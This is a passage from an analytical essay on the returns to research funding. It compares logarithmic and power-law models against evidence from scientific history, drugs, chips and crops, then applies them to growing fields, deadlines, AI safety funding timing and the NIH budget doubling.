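The logarithmic model fits less well when a single discovery dominates. Suppose that one of the 100 problems is worth as much as the other 99 together, and that researchers start with the easiest. If it is the 50th in order of difficulty, half the field's benefit arrives in one jump after about 209 units of effort. If it is the 90th, the jump comes after about 1,595. Progress on the minor problems doesn't show when the jump will come, so the gain from the last doubling of spending is no longer a good guide to the value of the next dollar. Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model here, or a hybrid of the two. The expected curve may then be logarithmic again, but only because nobody knows when the jump will come.

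### Drawing ideas and searching trees

Economists have also derived the logarithm from a model in which researchers try ideas at random and society uses only the best. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Summers) analyses how quality improves as the number of trials grows. If the trials are independent, each of the first K is equally likely to be the best, so the Kth has a 1/K chance of being the best so far, whatever the distribution of quality. The number of improvements therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of trials.

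The size of each improvement depends on how the quality of ideas is distributed. If quality has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, each record beats the previous one by 1 on average. The best of 10 ideas then has an expected quality of 2.9, the best of 100 has 5.2 and the best of 1,000 has 7.5, so every tenfold increase in trials adds about 2.3. A normal distribution has a thinner tail, so the quality of the best idea grows more slowly than a logarithm. A Pareto distribution has a much thicker tail, so the quality of the best idea grows as a power law. With an exponent of 2, ten times as many trials make the best idea about three times as good.

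Jones points out that new ideas often combine old ones, as recipes combine ingredients. If a cook can include or leave out each of 20 ingredients, there are about a million possible recipes, and a 21st ingredient doubles that number. If researchers pay to test recipes one at a time, and quality is exponentially distributed, returns to spending are logarithmic. But Jones lets research add whole ingredients, along with every recipe that uses them. With the same distribution of quality, each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and raises quality by about the same amount, so returns to spending don't diminish if ingredients all cost the same.

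*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* makes a similar argument about how much a planner gains from thinking for longer. Many plans are sequences of choices. If each step has ten options, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much search. If each further step improves the plan by the same amount, the returns to search are logarithmic.

Good judgement about which branches to ignore lets a planner see further ahead, but the number of steps still grows logarithmically with the number of sequences examined. A planner who can examine a million sequences sees 6 steps ahead with ten options per step, and 12 steps ahead after narrowing the options to three. Even then, each further step triples the number of sequences to examine.

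The result depends on the assumption of equal gain per step as heavily as Cotton-Barratt's depends on equal benefit from each group of problems. With ten options per step, gains that doubled at each step would give a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, while gains that halved would put a ceiling on the total. The post also considers a thinker who pursues the most promising lines of inquiry first. If each line takes the same effort but is less promising than the last by a constant factor, progress again has a ceiling, although the curve can look much like a logarithm over a fairly long range of effort.

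## Does the record of scientific progress fit a logarithmic curve?

Both of Cotton-Barratt's arguments depend on assumptions about difficulty and benefit that are hard to check directly, but the history of research offers an indirect check. Resources in most fields have grown roughly exponentially, so a logarithmic curve predicts the same amount of progress every year, while a power law predicts progress that speeds up. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a sixteenfold rise in resources should bring four times as much progress a year.

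### Counts of leading discoveries and scientists

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that the yearly number of first-rate discoveries had stayed roughly constant while resources grew exponentially, and inferred that returns were logarithmic. He restated the case in *Epistemology* (2003). By his figures, the scientific literature had grown by about 5% a year for two centuries, doubling about every 15 years, and the number of scientists had grown about as fast. As evidence that major discoveries had not sped up, he cited Nobel Prizes and academy memberships, the size of encyclopaedias and textbooks, and the number of branches into which scientists divide their subjects.

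Some of this evidence is weak. The Nobel rules allow at most one physics prize a year, shared by at most three people, so the count of prizes would have stayed flat even if great discoveries had become more frequent. The evidence from the branches of physics is mixed. An American register of scientists divided physics into 12 areas and 90 specialties in 1954, and into 16 areas and 210 specialties in 1970. The number of areas grew by 1.8% a year, but the number of specialties grew by 5.4%, about as fast as the literature.

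Rescher accepts that the answer depends on how good a discovery has to be before it counts. He suggests that the literature doubles every 15 years, that important results double perhaps every 30, and that only the most crucial insights arrive at a constant rate. Over 60 years, the yearly number of papers would then rise sixteenfold and the yearly number of important results fourfold, so important results would grow as the square root of the number of papers, a power law with an elasticity of 0.5. On his figures, a funder should expect logarithmic returns only if they value the most crucial insights alone, and a power law if they value all important results.

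His theoretical argument comes close to making the logarithm true by definition. He counts a piece of information as knowledge only if it adds more than some fixed percentage to what the field already has. If the threshold is 1%, there is room for about 70 such additions as a literature grows from 1 million papers to 2 million, and for another 70 as it grows from 10 million to 20 million. Counts of discoveries can test the law only if someone judges the importance of the discoveries by a different standard.

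*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) compared logarithmic and square-root curves on data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. It measured investment by the number of contributors to a field and returns by the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithm fitted mature phases, while the square root seemed to fit early phases better. The difference is large over a long range. If a field with 100 contributors has 10 first-rate ones, then at 10,000 contributors it would have 20 under a logarithmic law and 100 under a square-root law.

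Counting contributors avoids having to judge how much one discovery improves on another, and it shows whether the leading group grows more slowly than the field. It doesn't measure the value of the leaders' work, since a physicist who founds a new subject counts the same as one who barely makes the list. It also leaves out the cost of instruments. Historians may recognise only a limited number of leading figures per decade, however many people do work of that standard, which would keep the count flat just as the Nobel rules do. Cotton-Barratt also doubts how well the measure tracks progress.

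Two of Wagner-Döbler's own results complicate the case for a logarithmic curve. The relation between manpower and first-rate contributors fluctuated so strongly over time that a decade or two of data could appear to fit almost any curve. When he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, he found constant or increasing returns.

The square-root pattern in young fields may not need a separate law. Under the repaired logarithm, k ln(1 + R/R₀), raising total resources from 2 to 8 times R₀ doubles the benefit, because ln 9 is twice ln 3. A square root also doubles when resources quadruple, and if the two curves are matched at those endpoints, they differ by less than 4% in between. But quadrupling resources from 50 to 200 times R₀ raises the benefit by only 35%. A single logarithmic curve would look like a square root early on and like a plain logarithm later. Wagner-Döbler's finding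 is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with a real change in how a field works as it matures.

### Large fields and their leading papers

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied turnover among leading papers using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. The rank correlation between one year and the next is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field that publishes 100,000. Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the older work it built on.

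| Papers published in the field that year | Share that disrupt more than they develop | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Number in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column, which multiplies the first by the third, shows that larger fields produce more highly disruptive papers. The first tenfold increase in size multiplies their number by four, and the second by only 1.7. Returns on this measure diminish steeply, and faster at the top of the range than under a single power law, which would give the same multiple both times. But the logarithmic model predicts equal yearly progress in fields that grow at the same rate, whatever their size, and the largest fields produce 600 highly disruptive papers while the smallest produce 88.

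Chu and Evans attribute the pattern to readers who, faced with too many papers, fall back on well-known works, and to new ideas crowding each other out before any can spread. If they are right, the loss depends on how many papers are published each year, whereas in the logarithmic model it depends on the field's total spending to date. Slower growth would then help a field in a way the logarithmic model does not predict. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Large fields also tend to be old, and although field size still mattered after Chu and Evans controlled for the passage of time, they say they cannot rule out other causes. Citations also measure what scientists notice, and a field could make many useful discoveries without changing which papers are cited most.

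### Drugs, chips and crops

The number of new drugs is a measure of output that doesn't depend on fame. Cotton-Barratt cites US drug approvals, which have grown linearly while resources grew exponentially. He adds that it is unclear how much of this is because the easy discoveries have already been made. Stricter trial rules, for example, would also raise the cost of each approval.

The fullest data on drugs and several other technologies come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Charles Jones (of the recipe model) and colleagues (2017). They measured research effort as the number of researchers that research spending could have hired, calculated by dividing that spending by the wages of highly educated workers. For diseases, where spending data are poor, they used the number of published clinical trials instead. They compared effort with yearly progress, measured as the percentage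 rise in transistors per chip or in crop yield, the number of drugs approved, or the years of life saved by lower death rates.

| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Progress per unit of effort divided by | Yearly progress multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 1.0 (assumed) |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 0.4 |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 1.3 |
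| Cotton seed | 1969–2009 | 11 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 12 | 0.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 | 0.7 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | 1.0 |

The last column is the third divided by the fourth. If effort grew steadily, a logarithmic curve predicts a value of 1.0 in that column. The eight measured values vary widely around 1.0, with a median of 1.1. These exclude chips, because Bloom and colleagues assumed that density rose by a constant 35% a year. An elasticity of 0.5 would predict a value equal to the square root of the rise in effort, which is 3.0 for drugs and 4.9 for heart disease. Only the values for cotton and all cancers are close to what it predicts.

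The choice of years affects some of these results. Drug approvals per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 and then recovered, so a study that stopped in 2007 would have found much less progress per year than one that ran to 2014. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then less productive, with the gain per published trial falling from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder, which is closer to the greenhouse version of the wheat programme than to a plain logarithm.

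The measure of effort matters as much. Effort on cancer research rose 14-fold if only trials are counted, but 3.5-fold if all publications are. Yearly progress rose 2.9-fold in both cases, so the implied elasticity is about 0.4 with trials and 0.85 with publications. For cotton, counting research on pests and weeds as well as seed cuts the rise in effort from 11-fold to 1.7-fold, and research then appears to have become more productive. For chips, effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research is counted.

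In most of the cases, each further improvement takes more research effort regardless of these choices. The same is true of the US economy as a whole, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed a little. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion in the version published in the *American Economic Review*. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund (2020) extended the finding beyond the United States.

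### The shape depends on the unit of output

The table measures progress in chips and crops in percentages, which puts output on a logarithmic scale. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 3 million-fold, or 21.5 doublings, while yearly research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. If cumulative research grew in step with yearly effort, each doubling of research brought about 5.2 doublings of the transistor count. The table below shows the same history in several units, with the benefit of the first doubling of transistors set to 1.

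| Cumulative research (1971 = 1) | Transistors (1971 = 1) | Doublings of transistors | Benefit if each doubling is worth 10% more than the last | Benefit if each doubling is worth 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1,270 | 10.3 | 17 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 45,000 | 15.5 | 34 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 1.6 million | 20.6 | 61 | 8.9 |

Returns to chip research increase steeply when measured in transistors, where the total follows a power law with an exponent of about 5, but they are exactly logarithmic when measured in doublings. Funders care about the benefit to users, which depends on how much good each doubling does. If every doubling does the same amount of good, the total benefit is logarithmic. If each does 10% more good than the last, the total approaches a power law with an elasticity of about 0.7, and if each does 10% less, the total can never exceed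 10 times the benefit of the first doubling. The history of chip density doesn't show which of these is true. To find out, an economist would have to estimate what faster chips were worth to their users.

Those who prefer to measure progress in percentages argue that percentages describe what a discovery does. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) treats each discovery as a percentage change in transistor size, so a constant number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues also measure progress in percentages, but they call this a convenient definition and say a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

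Critics of the convention count absolute gains. An OECD essay illustrates the dispute with US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to roughly 150, while US agricultural research stayed about constant. In bushels, the same effort kept producing the same gain, so ideas did not get harder to find. In percentages, growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year, so they did. (Bloom and colleagues' 23-fold rise in effort covers corn seed alone and a longer period, which is how both descriptions of the input can be right.)

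For corn, absolute gains track benefit more closely than percentage gains do. An extra bushel feeds as many people when yields are 150 as when they are 100, and at a given price it earns the farmer as much. For national income, percentage gains are the better guide if, as Davidson assumes, a given percentage rise is worth the same to rich and poor. So a funder who measures well-being this way may see logarithmic returns where one who measures dollars sees a power law.

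Cotton-Barratt implicitly measures progress in percentages when he treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, as support for the logarithm. He compares it to the experience curve, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so that two breakthroughs that each halve the cost cut it to a quarter, then a steady percentage fall means a steady flow of breakthroughs. But each breakthrough is worth less per unit than the one before, since the first halving of a $100 cost saves $50 and the second saves $25. Unless people buy many more units as the price falls, the total saving has a ceiling.

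Medical progress can largely be measured directly as benefit, because a year of life is already a benefit. US life expectancy at birth has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and Bloom and colleagues note that it is one of the few economic goods that grows linearly. Medical research has grown exponentially, so this linear rise looks consistent with logarithmic returns. But they also cite a finding that life expectancy for women in the longest-lived country has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840, when organised medical research barely existed. Incomes, clean water and food probably account for much of that rise, so its steadiness is poor evidence about the returns to research.

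### The idea equation

Growth economists put the question of units into a single equation. Jones and Summers's model, which links productivity growth to the number of researchers, is one version of it. With symbols closer to those of Bloom and colleagues, it reads

growth rate of A = α × S^λ / A^β

A is now the level of any technology, such as transistors per chip. S is research effort in a given year, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which allows for duplicated work, is the same as Jones and Summers's σ, and β equals 1 − θ. When β is 0, the next percentage gain in A takes as much research effort as the last. When β is higher, each percentage gain takes more effort as A rises.

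To see what curve this gives, set λ to 1 and write R for all the research done since some starting date, when the technology was at A₀. The equation becomes dA/dR = αA^(1−β). For any β above zero, integrating it gives

ln(A/A₀) = (1/β) × ln(1 + R/R₀)

where R₀ is a constant equal to A₀^β/(αβ). This is the repaired logarithmic formula, with k equal to 1/β, provided that benefit is proportional to the logarithm of A. If benefit is proportional to A itself, the same equation gives a power law with an exponent that approaches 1/β. Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β show how different the results can be.

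| Case | β | One doubling of cumulative research multiplies A by |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 32 |
| Cotton seed | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 1.23 |
| Corn seed | 7.2 | 1.10 |

In every row, the percentage gain in A per doubling of research stays constant once R is large, so ln A grows logarithmically with R in all four cases. Returns measured in A itself increase for chips and diminish for the other three. The exponent for the US economy is about 0.3. If cumulative research rose a hundredfold, the next dollar's effect on ln A would fall to a hundredth of its present value, but its effect on A would fall only to about a twenty-sixth.

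The equation gives neither curve when β is zero or negative. When β is zero, ln A rises linearly with research, so A grows exponentially. When β is negative, each gain makes the next one easier, and A becomes infinite after a finite amount of research. Bloom and colleagues' broader measure of cotton research gives a β of −0.9. Nobody expects cotton yields to become infinite, so that estimate describes forty years of data but is useless for forecasting. No value of β makes A itself exactly logarithmic in research, because the difficulty of further gains would have to rise exponentially with A, which is faster than A^β rises for any β.

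Duplication makes the return depend on when money is spent as well as how much. Suppose λ is 0.75 and a funder has $100 million to spend on a technology. Spending it all in one year gives 100^0.75, or 32 units of effective research. Spreading it evenly over ten years gives 10 × 10^0.75, or 56 units. The logarithmic model assumes that benefit depends only on cumulative resources, which is not true in this case. If effort grows at a steady rate, though, the curve keeps its shape, and λ/β replaces 1/β.

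When effort and technology both grow steadily, we can estimate only the ratio λ/β from the record, because the growth rate of A then equals λ/β times the growth rate of effort. For chips, the growth rates are 35% for A and 6.8% for effort, so the ratio is about 5, which fits λ = 1 with β = 0.2 just as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1. Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1, partly because their wage-based measure of effort already gives less weight to less talented recruits. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes dividing one growth rate by the other as suitable for rough estimates, and warns that estimates of the equation can be highly uncertain or unreliable.

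### Which findings separate a logarithm from other curves?

Evidence can distinguish a logarithm from other curves with diminishing returns only if it measures something close to benefit over a wide range of resources. The chip, crop and whole-economy figures don't measure benefit closely enough. They show that a given percentage improvement takes more and more research, which is compatible with a logarithm, with many power laws and, for chips measured in transistors, with increasing returns. Chu and Evans's results have the same problem, because attention to new papers can decline while their usefulness does not. Rescher's prize counts would almost certainly have been the same whatever the shape of the curve.

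Wagner-Döbler's comparison can distinguish a logarithm from a square root, since he tested both on the same data, but it concerns the number of eminent scientists. Drug approvals and years of life saved are the closest measures of benefit, although a count of approvals gives minor and major drugs equal weight. The results for drugs, breast cancer and heart disease are hard to reconcile with an elasticity as high as 0.5, but they can't rule out a low one. Yearly drug approvals rose 1.8-fold while effort rose ninefold, which fits an elasticity of 0.27 better than it fits a logarithm. The results for all cancers fit an elasticity of 0.4 or more.

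A field whose budget stopped growing would provide a sharper test, because the logarithmic model predicts how much its progress should slow. Corn may be such a case. If spending on agricultural research had grown by 5% a year before 1980, the total accumulated by 1980 would have equalled about 20 years of spending at the 1980 level. After 28 more years at the 1980 level, the total would have equalled 48 years of such spending, and yearly progress should have fallen by 58%. Yearly gains in corn yields fell by a third when measured in percentages and did not fall when measured in bushels. Neither result fits a logarithmic curve under the assumed spending history, but research can take decades to reach farmers' fields, so yields in the 1990s may still have reflected budget growth in the 1960s.

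As with the wheat programme, the choice of curve matters mostly for a large expansion. If cumulative resources rose tenfold, the marginal return would fall to 19% of its present level with the elasticity of 0.27 that fits drug approvals, compared with 10% on a logarithmic curve.

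## How does the calculation change when a field is growing fast?

On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar is worth k divided by the field's total resources. If the field grows by 2% a year, using the total in five years instead of today's makes little difference to the result. If it grows by 30% a year, the total nearly quadruples in that time, so the choice changes the result by almost a factor of four.

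Suppose funders have spent $1 billion on a field and will spend $0.3 billion this year, with annual spending growing by 30% a year. The results have to be ready in five years, by which time total spending will be about $3.7 billion. If k is $3 billion, each doubling of the total adds about $2.1 billion of benefit. A funder could divide k by any of three amounts.

| Amount under k | Size | Value of the next dollar |
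|---|---|---|
| This year's spending | $0.3 billion | $10.00 |
| Total so far | $1 billion | $3.00 |
| Total at the deadline | $3.7 billion | $0.81 |

The three values are in the ratio 12 to 3.7 to 1. Two make the field look like a good use of funding, and the other makes it look like a poor one.

### Work that has to be ready by a deadline

If all that matters is what researchers know at the deadline, the marginal return is k divided by the total spent by the deadline. An extra dollar adds one dollar to that total whenever a funder spends it, so it is worth 81 cents.

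The return is 81 cents per dollar even for a donor who gives today, when the field still has projects worth $3 per dollar. Next month's money would have paid for those projects anyway. That money now goes to the next projects in the queue, and so on until the deadline. The donation therefore adds only the work at the end of the queue, where the return has fallen to 81 cents.

The total at the deadline is a forecast. If yearly spending starts at $0.3 billion and grows at other rates, the results are:

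| Growth in yearly spending | Total at the deadline | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.5 billion | $1.20 |
| 10% | $2.8 billion | $1.06 |
| 30% | $3.7 billion | $0.81 |
| 60% | $5.7 billion | $0.52 |

If a funder can't tell whether growth will be 10% or 60%, their estimate of the value of a dollar could therefore be off by a factor of two. Using the wrong total would cause a much larger error.

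On these assumptions a dollar does the same good in any year before the deadline. That favours waiting, because a dollar invested at 5% grows to $1.28 in five years. But the formula leaves out some reasons to give early. Researchers duplicate less of each other's work when funders spread the money over more years, and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

### Work that is useful as soon as it is done

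Much research has no deadline. A new treatment helps patients from the day doctors start using it, so finding it sooner is valuable even if someone else would have found it later. In this case k is a yearly benefit, so each doubling of resources adds 0.69k in every later year.

Imagine two curves of yearly benefit over time, one with an extra dollar spent now and one without. With R as today's total and *g* as its growth rate, the gap between the curves after *t* years is

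k ln(Re^(gt) + 1) − k ln(Re^(gt)) ≈ (k/R)e^(−gt)

The gap shrinks because the extra dollar becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. What the dollar achieves altogether is the area between the curves, which is the sum of these gaps over all future years:

total gain = k/(gR)

Since *g* times R is roughly the field's yearly spending, the total benefit of an extra dollar in this case is roughly k divided by this year's budget. If k is $3 billion a year in the invented field, the extra dollar brings $2.31 of benefit in the first year, $1.78 in the second and $10 in total.

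Checking the units shows when this formula has been misapplied. With a deadline, k is a single sum, so dividing $3 billion by $0.3 billion a year gives ten years, not $10 per dollar. The 80,000 Hours rubric compares yearly benefits with yearly spending, so the units match for most problems. The mistake is easier to make with a one-off benefit, such as a lower risk of extinction.

Cotton-Barratt describes the gain as time saved, as in his fusion estimate. A dollar saves less time as budgets grow. In the invented field, which grows by 30% a year, the gap between the curves halves about every 2.6 years, and 73% of the gain comes in the first five years. At 3% growth, the gap takes 23 years to halve. Discounting therefore matters less in fast-growing fields. A 5% discount rate reduces the gain by 18% at 30% growth and by 63% at 3% growth.

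Cotton-Barratt applies the formula to a medical example in which resources grow by 3% a year and research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade. If funders doubled medical research for one year and then returned to their old plans, total resources would be about 3% higher, so children born the next year would gain 0.6 months of healthy life. Children born 23 years later would gain only 0.3 months, because by then the field would have done most of the extra work anyway. Adding up the gains for all later years of births gives 0.6/0.03, or the equivalent of 20 months for every child born in a single year.

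If 130 million children are born each year and a year of medical research costs $300 billion, that research yields about 217 million years of healthy life, at about $1,400 each. With a 5% discount rate, the cost rises to about $3,800 each. These round numbers only illustrate the method, and they depend on the generous assumption that research causes the whole rise in healthy life expectancy.

Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the right figure if work not done now could never be done later. The extra year of research would then be worth 60 months over the next hundred years of births, instead of 19. Using the average when the work could be done later would overstate the benefit about threefold.

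An early solution also frees the money that people would have spent looking for it. Cotton-Barratt counts this benefit separately and multiplies it by a factor for how well other people will spend the money, such as 0.8. In his fusion example, the freed money adds only about 8 cents per dollar if spending grows by 3% a year and money earns 3% interest. If spending grew by 30% a year, a solution would come much sooner and the freed money would be worth about 31 cents, still much less than the $22 he estimates for the earlier solution itself.

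### Money that enlarges the field

The calculation so far assumes that an extra dollar doesn't change what other people spend. In practice it may attract more money, for example by training someone who later wins grants, or it may lead other funders to give less because the best projects already have support. Cotton-Barratt expects little reaction in the very short term and some displacement in the long term, and considers the medium term uncertain.

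Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers the extreme case in which a field's growth depends entirely on the work already done. If a donor raises the total by 1% today, it stays 1% higher for as long as the field keeps growing. In the invented case, a dollar given now becomes $3.71 by the deadline. Each of those dollars is worth 81 cents, so together they are worth $3, which is k divided by the total so far. A later deadline lowers the value of each dollar but gives the original dollar longer to multiply. These two effects cancel, so the date of the deadline no longer matters.

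He considers this assumption unrealistic, and most fields probably fall between the two extremes. If a dollar attracts one more dollar before the deadline, the two together are worth $1.62.

The attracted money also has a cost, because its owners could have spent it on something else. Suppose the extra $2.71 would have done $1 of good per dollar elsewhere. The early dollar's net benefit is then $3.00 minus $2.71, or 29 cents, less than the 81 cents it would have achieved without attracting any money. Attracting money to a field is an advantage only if that money does more good there than it would have done elsewhere.

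### Uncertain deadlines

If nobody knows the deadline, a funder has to average the value of a dollar over the possible dates. Suppose the deadline in the invented case is equally likely to be two years away or ten. The total will be $1.7 billion in two years and $13.8 billion in ten, so the next dollar is worth $1.78 with the early deadline and 22 cents with the late one, an average of $1.00. The value at the average deadline, six years, is only 62 cents. The early deadline accounts for 89% of the expected value.

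Cotton-Barratt makes this argument for research on AI safety. People working on the problem today are the only ones who can help if advanced AI comes soon, while many others will have time to help if it comes later. He compares two scenarios: "soon", in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and "later", in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of work aimed at the soon scenario, relative to work aimed at the later one, is the product of three ratios:

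- how likely the soon scenario is, compared with the later one
- how well people can aim work today at the soon scenario, compared with the later one
- how much work the problem will receive in total in the later scenario, compared with the soon one

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so work on the soon scenario looked about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. If growth depends entirely on past work, the calculation uses past totals instead of future ones and leaves out today's ability to aim. The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On that figure, work on the later scenario is about 50% more valuable.

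Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models, and concludes that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. He also thinks the models weakly favour more work on the soon scenario, in which funders may be underinvesting. That support is weak because the individual estimates vary widely. Combining the lowest answers to each question gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The likelihoods are also out of date, because he wrote in 2015 that almost everyone thought AI much more likely to come later than soon, and that is no longer true. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing else changed, the ratios would be 15 and 3.

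*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by the research group Forethought, questions how far this reasoning goes. Some projects, such as building a community of AI safety researchers in China, take a long time to produce results, and funders lose value by delaying them. Concentrating on early deadlines would leave these projects underfunded. But Forethought also notes that research aimed at an early deadline trains people who can move to other problems if the deadline turns out to be late, which makes the research more valuable in that scenario than Cotton-Barratt's simpler model allows.

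### A 2022 model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate how quickly funders should spend their money. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Cook and Corlouer imagine one philanthropist who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and can spend it on research or on influence over AI developers. In words, their model is:

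- Money grows with interest and falls with spending.
- Each year's addition to research is that year's research spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending produces 23% more.
- Influence follows a similar rule with a power of 0.2, but costs more as other groups compete for it.
- The chance that AGI goes well depends on research and influence together. It follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.
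- The philanthropist chooses the schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI. Success counts for 2% less with each year that passes, because another catastrophe might come first.

This model is quite different from the logarithmic one because its powers apply to each year's spending, not to the cumulative total. Spreading $100 million over ten years therefore produces five times as much research as spending it all in one year. Money saved for a last-minute effort produces little, so the philanthropist has a strong reason to start early.

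Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were together spending at most 3% of their capital each year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. The highest rate came from assuming that AGI would probably arrive by about 2030 and that making it safe would be hard. If safety was hard but AGI was likely to arrive around 2050, the best rate was below 10%, because funders did better to let their money grow until they had enough to reach the steep part of the S-curve. In most cases, the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest.

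These results are now mainly of historical interest. Cook and Corlouer assumed about $4 billion of available capital, including part of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, but his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Cook later said he hoped to update the model to reflect lower funding and earlier forecasts of AGI.

The economist Phil Trammell found a mathematical error in how the model treats a "fire alarm", a late warning that lets the philanthropist spend the remaining money just before AGI arrives. The model can raise spending to one power before the alarm and a different power after it, which makes the comparison depend on the units of money. Suppose the powers are 0.3 and 0.5 and the philanthropist spends $10 million. The money produces 1.6 times as much research after the alarm as before it if measured in millions of dollars, but 25 times as much if measured in dollars.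 Cook accepted the criticism but replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm. He has not calculated corrected results for the cases that include it.

Trammell's other objection also affects the main results. The best schedule for someone who controls the whole budget may be wrong for one funder among several, because the others may respond by spending less or more. Cook thought that funders worried about AI risk had similar enough goals to be treated as one funder. But he and Corlouer also said that leaving out outsiders' research was probably the model's biggest weakness. This omission is serious in a fast-growing field, because other people's spending largely determines the total at the deadline.

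The forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives another model, in which the best rate is no more than 5% a year even if AGI comes early. The post admits that the model is wrong. For early AGI, the two models' rates differ by up to a factor of seven, so neither model is a sound basis for choosing a particular rate.

### When money grows faster than the number of researchers

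All these formulas assume that twice as much money buys twice as much research effort. A field whose budget grows by 30% a year doubles its spending in under three years, less time than it takes to train a scientist.

The best-documented case is the NIH, whose budget Congress raised from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the increase at 76% after general inflation, compared with 40% over the previous decade. Growth then stopped, and by 2007 the budget had lost about 11% of its purchasing power in biomedical research.

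| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average award | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

While the NIH budget doubled, the number of awards rose by 30% and their average size by 59%, so most of the extra money went into larger grants. The success rate barely changed until the budget stopped growing. It then fell, because the NIH made fewer awards while the scientists who had joined the field during the boom still needed grants. *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (The Finch and Pea, 2012) quotes an account of universities borrowing to expand and hiring researchers whose salaries depended on winning grants.

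Rejected proposals used up research time. Successful applicants for new projects needed an average of 1.6 submissions per award in 1997 and 2.1 in 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that resubmitting delayed a project by perhaps a year. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, 2012) found that researchers spent significantly more time writing proposals than before the doubling.

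A field can be in trouble when its budget merely stops growing, because it then needs fewer recruits. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 scientists in five years, it has to recruit 150 to 170 a year. Once it stops growing, it needs only 75 a year, so more than half of the places for newcomers disappear. If the same growth took 20 years, recruitment would peak at about 99 a year and then fall by only a quarter.

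In biomedicine, the burden fell on young researchers. The number of postdocs, who work in other scientists' laboratories after their doctorates, rose quickly while funding doubled, but the number of scientists leading laboratories hardly changed. Much of the increase came from abroad. More money could thus attract junior staff within a few years, but it could not produce experienced people to lead them nearly as fast.

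Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and the share of American scientific articles in biology and medicine did not rise. They caution that nobody knows what would have happened without the money, and that the papers may have improved in quality.

The logarithmic model predicts a visible change in the rate of progress but only a small change in the total. If spending had long grown at its earlier pace of about 3.4% a year, cumulative spending by 1998 would have equalled about 30 years at that year's level. By 2003 the doubling would have raised the cumulative total only 4% or 5% above its old path, but progress that year should have been about 40% faster than on the old path. The count of papers was steady and shows no sign of this increase, though the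 delay between a grant and its results would hide some of it.

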